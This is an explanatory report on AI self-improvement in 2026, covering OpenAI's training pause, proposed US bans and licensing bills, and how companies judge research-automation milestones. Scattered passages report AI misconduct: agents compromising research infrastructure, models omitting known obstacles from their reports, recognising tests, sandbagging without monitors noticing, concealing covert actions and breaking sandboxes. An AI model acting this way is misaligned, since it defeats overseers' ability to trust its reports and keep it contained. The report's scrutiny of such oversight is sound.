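Pausing is the most drastic precaution, and until 2026 there was little evidence of its effects. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most experiments on Astra-class models tested the new safety and security measures.

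On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on the model. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and was still delaying some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI acted voluntarily, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also volunteered its plans to the White House.

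The most useful result for planners comes from the week after the 7 August restrictions, when the two-week pause was over. OpenAI found that the computing power its reinforcement learning work gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction.

These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra's class. If Astra-class work started at 100 units, the other work must have started at about 293:

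| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI had restricted only Astra, so researchers hadn't evaded the restrictions by using other models. But they could have used the spare computing power to test training methods that would later improve Astra or its successor. A planner who wants to slow self-improvement therefore has to decide what happens to the computing power as well as which model to stop. If the planner is only worried that one model might attack other systems, moving work to safer models is a good outcome.

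One company's figures for one week can't show what a longer or industry-wide pause would do. Forlini wrote in August that it was difficult to say whether the new safeguards were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the incident.

### Reporting and redirecting research

Governments would need better information to decide when to require any of this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much AI's ideas contribute to improvements. They recommend policies that would work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow. They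 also treat research agents as a current security problem, because someone who compromised an agent with access to a laboratory's code, data and models could subtly influence future systems.

Fist, Khan and colleagues take a similar approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American policy research organisation. They want measures that have small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. If governments need to slow that research, they propose first setting thresholds for severe risk, then giving any company that passes one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. OpenAI's experience supports this focus on how companies allocate resources. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the plan's benefits would outweigh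 its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly.

### Proposals to ban or license self-improvement

Some members of the US Congress want to go much further. Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that violators could face criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

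Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also qualify. The first part of this definition is close to the usual meaning of human-level AI and just as vague. Larch, the imaginary system from earlier, would probably be illegal under it. But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill as covering AI that *surpasses* people in most fields, which Larch might not do.

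HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning traits, including recursive self-improvement. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until a new federal department was running. The House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Once the department was running, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions were still in committee in November.

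A limit on training computation is much easier to enforce than one based on a definition of superintelligence, but it doesn't track self-improvement closely. SEAL's seven-billion-weight model, for example, would fall far below the limit. A ban on modifying covered systems would stop most research on successors to the leading models, but taken literally it would also stop a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous flaw.

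Another bill would leave development legal but require companies to be able to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members from different parties proposed in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) first reported the bill's text. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Ted Lieu's office, puts the penalty for ignoring an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. The bill would generally cover systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The revenue test suits commercial products better than an unreleased model that does research inside a laboratory.

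*Iron Makes Iron*, a November essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in detail against banning RSI. It distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and develops its own successor. Weak recursion is very common. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. The essay supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, along with outside evaluators and audits. But it argues that banning weak recursion would block valuable research without making AI safer for anyone, since companies use AI to monitor other AI, find security flaws and study alignment.

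The point about safety work is good, because OpenAI's new monitoring depends on AI investigators. The distinction is harder to use in a law. AI could take over research one task at a time while people kept signing the approvals, and the essay requires human control to be real. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A legislator would have to answer that, since a "self-improving system" could mean a scaffold, a model or a whole company that uses AI.

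Critics also warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive, and the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Supporters of strict controls reply that safeguards must be in place before AI becomes too capable for people to manage. OpenAI concedes much of their case, writing that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Requiring human approval and complete logs when AI develops a successor would address that danger more directly than banning every use of AI to improve AI. The requirement would still need inspectors who could tell whether the approval was genuine or only a formality.

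The precautions in the following table differ mostly in what they protect.

| Method | Main failure | Warning sign | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based rewriting | Wrong axioms, or no way to approve an equally powerful reasoner | Behaviour differs from what the proof predicted | Test the axioms against real behaviour |
| Rewriting the scaffold | Gaming the evaluator | Scores rise on the system's own tests but not on hidden ones | Keep tests and records out of the agent's reach |
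| Training on self-generated data | Accumulating errors | The AI judge's scores rise while outside accuracy doesn't | Check data independently and keep earlier versions |
| Searching for algorithms and chip code | Hidden errors in code that passes its tests | Results change on new inputs | Run separate correctness tests before use |
| Research that produces a successor | Flaws pass to the next model | The same odd behaviour appears in successive models | Log all training, test alignment before internal use, secure the weights and require human approval |
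| Research by many agents | Review falls behind | Unreviewed work builds up, or agents use unknown channels | Limit unreviewed changes, monitor automatically and be ready to pause |
| Improving the hardware supply chain | Faults spread through physical production | Simulated and real results differ | Test physical samples before expanding production |

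## Judging whether a milestone has been reached

A precaution tied to a milestone takes effect only when someone decides that a model has reached the milestone. AI companies made several such decisions about self-improvement in 2026, nearly always about their own models. To evaluate a decision, a reader needs to know how the company had defined the milestone, what it measured, who judged the result and what followed.

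### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the goal already included tasks of a few days in March, so OpenAI didn't switch to an easier definition at the last moment.

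The definition is modest, though. Gear Live (2026) points out that the tasks are well defined, that a person steers the work, and that it lasts days instead of months. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so it covers both a system that finishes one task in four and one that finishes nine in ten. OpenAI's own success rates, as noted earlier, were 25% for one kind of work and 79% for another.

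An AI classifier produced those rates by judging whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Agents also had help, including in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks mentioned earlier. This is consistent with the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and real interns ask for help too. But an intervention could be a one-line clarification or a rescue from a hopeless approach, and the figure doesn't separate them. Eight hours is also only one working day. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so they probably need more help with tasks that take a few days.

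### Why more use doesn't mean faster progress

The best-known figure from the announcement is that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure means about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Kahn describes it as more than three days of research *output* for each day that people work, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran.

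Suppose a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug, each runs for six hours, and one of them finds it. The researcher has used three agent-workdays on a bug that a colleague might have fixed in an afternoon. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that this figure is easy to mistake for three additional researchers. The figure can also understate the work done, because agents are often several times faster than people at tasks they can do. Eight hours of agent time could replace a week of human work or contribute nothing.

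Even if all the output were useful, the work that agents can't do would still limit the speedup. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its usage figures. It also expects the least automatable tasks, and perhaps computing power, to become the bottlenecks.

The company's other figures need similar care:

- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. This shows that researchers found agents worth using, but it doesn't measure what they got for the money. "Researcher" also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.
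- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI's computing power had grown too, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.
- Researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal help channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This is better evidence, because it suggests that agents had removed a real delay, but it covers only one kind of work.
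- High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. Counting text probably understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, however.

Three days before the announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and judged that it did not meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 78% of OpenAI's research-debugging problems, below the score the company treats as a sign of High capability. This judgement is compatible with the announcement because High requires the impact of a very capable mid-career engineer, which is more than would be expected of an intern.

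The consequences also differed. The intern was a research goal, so reaching it didn't oblige OpenAI to do anything, whereas a High rating would have required stronger security controls. A company therefore has a reason to be stricter when judging whether it has crossed a threshold than when judging whether it has met a goal.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

Ten weeks later, OpenAI gave a different answer for a newer model in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but put GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

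OpenAI used the same five kinds of test as before. It now classes debugging and kernel writing as "Initial Stage" evaluations, and small-model training, post-training and machine-learning competitions as "Secondary Stage". thezvi doubts that these tests give a complete picture but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model, though outsiders can't check that experience.

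OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model *deployed externally* to meet the High threshold, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier. This matters because an unreleased model can still speed up research. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

After the rating, OpenAI said such a model might corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for instance by altering test results or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. It said the model might also obtain credentials or model weights and run without authorisation. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment during training and testing. thezvi credits the company for admitting that the model had reached High, but does not expect the safeguards to be enough in the cases that matter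 most.

Misleading accounts of experiments would also make the next determination harder. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI had already found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

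A finding that a model has passed a threshold is usually more credible than a finding that it hasn't. A model can't easily fake a faster kernel if the test is sound, but it could fail to write one that it was capable of writing. The company also has a reason to prefer a finding that the model hasn't passed, since a High rating brings extra costs.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's determinations about automated research have so far been negative, so they deserve more scrutiny on this point. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. In the first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "very low" and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks to a high standard but was far from fully automating research.

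That judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR reviewed this part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

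Even if all 16 had said the model could not replace a researcher, and Anthropic had chosen them at random, as many as 17% of its staff might have disagreed, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. The miscounted answer therefore made little statistical difference, though it is a worrying mistake in a safety report that relies on so few answers.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it automated all of it. A larger survey wouldn't solve this problem, because even if 1,600 employees had agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace them, it might still have made them twice as fast.

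METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. This evidence is a reasonable basis for accepting the rating now, but it couldn't have supported Anthropic's decision to release the model. METR also published an updated review that anticipated the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

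*Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for April's Claude Mythos Preview, records that capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed this to human research and judged that the model couldn't yet substitute for its researchers, especially senior ones. It was less confident in this view than it had been for any earlier model.

By its second risk report, on 14 August, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" because its best internal tests were no longer keeping up with the models. Anthropic rated the risk "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as unchanged, but the summary of the February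 report gives it as "very low".

The August report also disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi compares two measurements of it. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If that's right, a planner who followed the general index, or only the models on sale, would have missed much of the improvement in research ability.

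Anthropic said it had no plan to release Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new evidence lowered Anthropic's confidence and raised the risk rating but didn't meet the threshold.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times its earlier pace. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, and again determined that its threshold for automated research had not been met. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accuses the company of gaslighting readers, arguing that after METR's report it could not confidently say the threshold had not been met.

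Anthropic can defend the determination as a best guess. On METR's figures, AI accounted for only about a 1.7x speedup. Progress may also have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period, whereas Anthropic now sets its threshold relative to its fastest pace without significant help from AI. If that pace was 20% above METR's baseline, the total speedup falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x.

The same adjustment lowers the upper end of METR's range from a threefold speedup to 2.5-fold, which is still well above a doubling. "Probably not met" is therefore a fair summary of the evidence, but "not met" is too strong. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold applies if the company *expects* a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one.

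The two organisations were also describing different models. METR's estimate concerned the effect of a newer internal system, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. But for judging how fast Anthropic is progressing, the model most useful to its staff matters more than the one it is releasing, so finding that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold doesn't settle whether the company as a whole has crossed it.

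Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR helped Anthropic test the underlying model before release. However, the early version of Model 3 that METR received was stronger at AI research than the released one, so METR's results are a cautious basis for judging the release. Judgments of the company's pace should also take into account that its researchers have access to a better model than the public does.

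Both 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and research into the models' internals. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier models in several tests, especially when monitors couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic still considered the model's absolute performance on the new tests of covert action low enough to support its safety argument.

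### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI made a much broader claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios headlined its 2026 report *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

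Brockman was predicting how people will later describe the period, which is a weaker claim than a determination that AGI had been reached. He didn't tie the remark to a test that Astra had passed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, but nobody at the launch presented a measurement of that.

The most striking evidence came from the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra achieved this with OpenAI's own scaffold and scored much lower with the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, was very impressed by the model but said that saturating the test did not prove AGI, because its closed and predictable games don't capture real-world complexity.

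Such a declaration could once have had large financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included an exclusivity clause that would end when OpenAI reached AGI. Terms the companies announced in October 2025 would have required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. The companies scrapped the AGI-linked terms in April 2026, so by September OpenAI could talk about an "AGI era" without triggering the clause or needing a panel to verify the claim.

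Dropping the clause helped by removing a financial reason to declare AGI early, but it also meant that a partner no longer had a financial reason to contest a weak claim. Nothing equivalent has replaced the panel, so OpenAI's claim is still its own fairly tentative opinion.

The claim was also weak evidence about self-improvement. OpenAI called this the AGI era in the same week that it rated Astra below High for AI research. Axios also reported, less prominently, that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. This detail is more relevant because it means AI was directly involved in making a successor, whether or not anyone calls those models AGI.

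People outside the companies also use the label loosely. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" after trying it in November. Mollick's tests included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. "Jagged" is a helpful qualification because it implies gaps, but it doesn't specify whether they are in the abilities that AI research needs.

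### Self-certification and changing thresholds

Gear Live's main complaint about the research intern goal is that OpenAI set it, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. This does limited harm when no rule is attached to the goal, but it is a bigger problem for a threshold. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group *may* review its determinations and a board committee may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation whose models they are judging.

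Outside reviewers have examined some of Anthropic's risk reports, but not all. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a trial risk report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, and METR also reviewed part of the February report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't, and thezvi thinks it should next time. The August report included a review by Claude, which is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic but raised the useful criticism that a company may end up managing whatever it knows it will measure.

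Companies also reword thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic changed its research threshold in February, clarified it in April and narrowed it in July, a few weeks before reporting in August that it hadn't been met. Anthropic also said in August that its research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, which is close to the test it had used in April. If that is right, the July revision didn't change the August result, although the timing looks bad. It could change a later result if AI keeps progress steady while research gets harder.

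thezvi expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to treat their thresholds as serious but not literal. If a model technically crosses a line and seems harmless, they will find a way round the rule; if it is obviously dangerous without technically crossing, they will act anyway. thezvi credits both with good release decisions so far, but argues that they should honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count. Companies rushing towards a release will always be able to find reasons for an exception.

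A company needs some freedom to relax its rules, or it will never dare to write strict ones. It should make such changes when no model is close to the milestone. If a change can't wait, the company could publish its judgment of whether the model has reached the milestone under both the old and new wording, which would take very little extra work.

OpenAI has responded to critics of self-reporting by saying that its measurements are preliminary and that it published its methods to encourage other companies to do the same. It also wants the law to require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A legal duty to publish would make companies easier to compare, but each would still be judging its own progress unless the law also gave someone else the right to check.

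### What outside assessors can see and publish

Both companies expanded outside access this autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

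OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

These arrangements are a large improvement on testing a finished model for a few days before launch, since an assessor has to see internal work to judge a research speedup. METR could not have made its 1.9 estimate without Anthropic's internal data. But redactions can remove the evidence readers most need, as happened with that estimate. Delays also matter more when progress is fast. At 1.9 times the usual pace, a company makes almost six months' worth of usual progress while a report is delayed by three months.

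The assessors also lack the authority to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). If METR had concluded the opposite, OpenAI would still have made the decision, though publication would have made the disagreement harder to ignore.

### A checklist for reading a claim

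1. Find the definition that was in force before testing began. If the company has since changed it, apply both versions to the same evidence.
2. Look for missing quantities, especially the success rate, the share of tasks covered, the cost and the amount of human help.
3. Check the unit. Agent-hours, spending and lines of code measure use. For evidence of speed, look for how much longer the same result would have taken without AI.
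4. Recalculate the result with every uncertain or excluded case counted as a failure, then with every one counted as a success.
5. Find out whether the tests could have registered a more capable model. If they were saturated, a low rating may only mean that the company has run out of tests.
6. Identify the exact model. The company may be using a stronger one internally than the one it tested or released.
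7. If the finding is that a model falls short, look for evidence that it wasn't holding back.
8. Work out what the opposite verdict would have cost the people who made the decision.
9. Check what outside assessors saw, whether they finished before the decision, and who could cut or delay their report.
10. See what the company has to do differently now. If the answer is nothing, it has announced a goal, whatever it calls the milestone.
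11. Separate general ability from AI research. A claim of AGI doesn't establish that a model can improve its successor, and a model may be able to do so long before anyone makes that claim.
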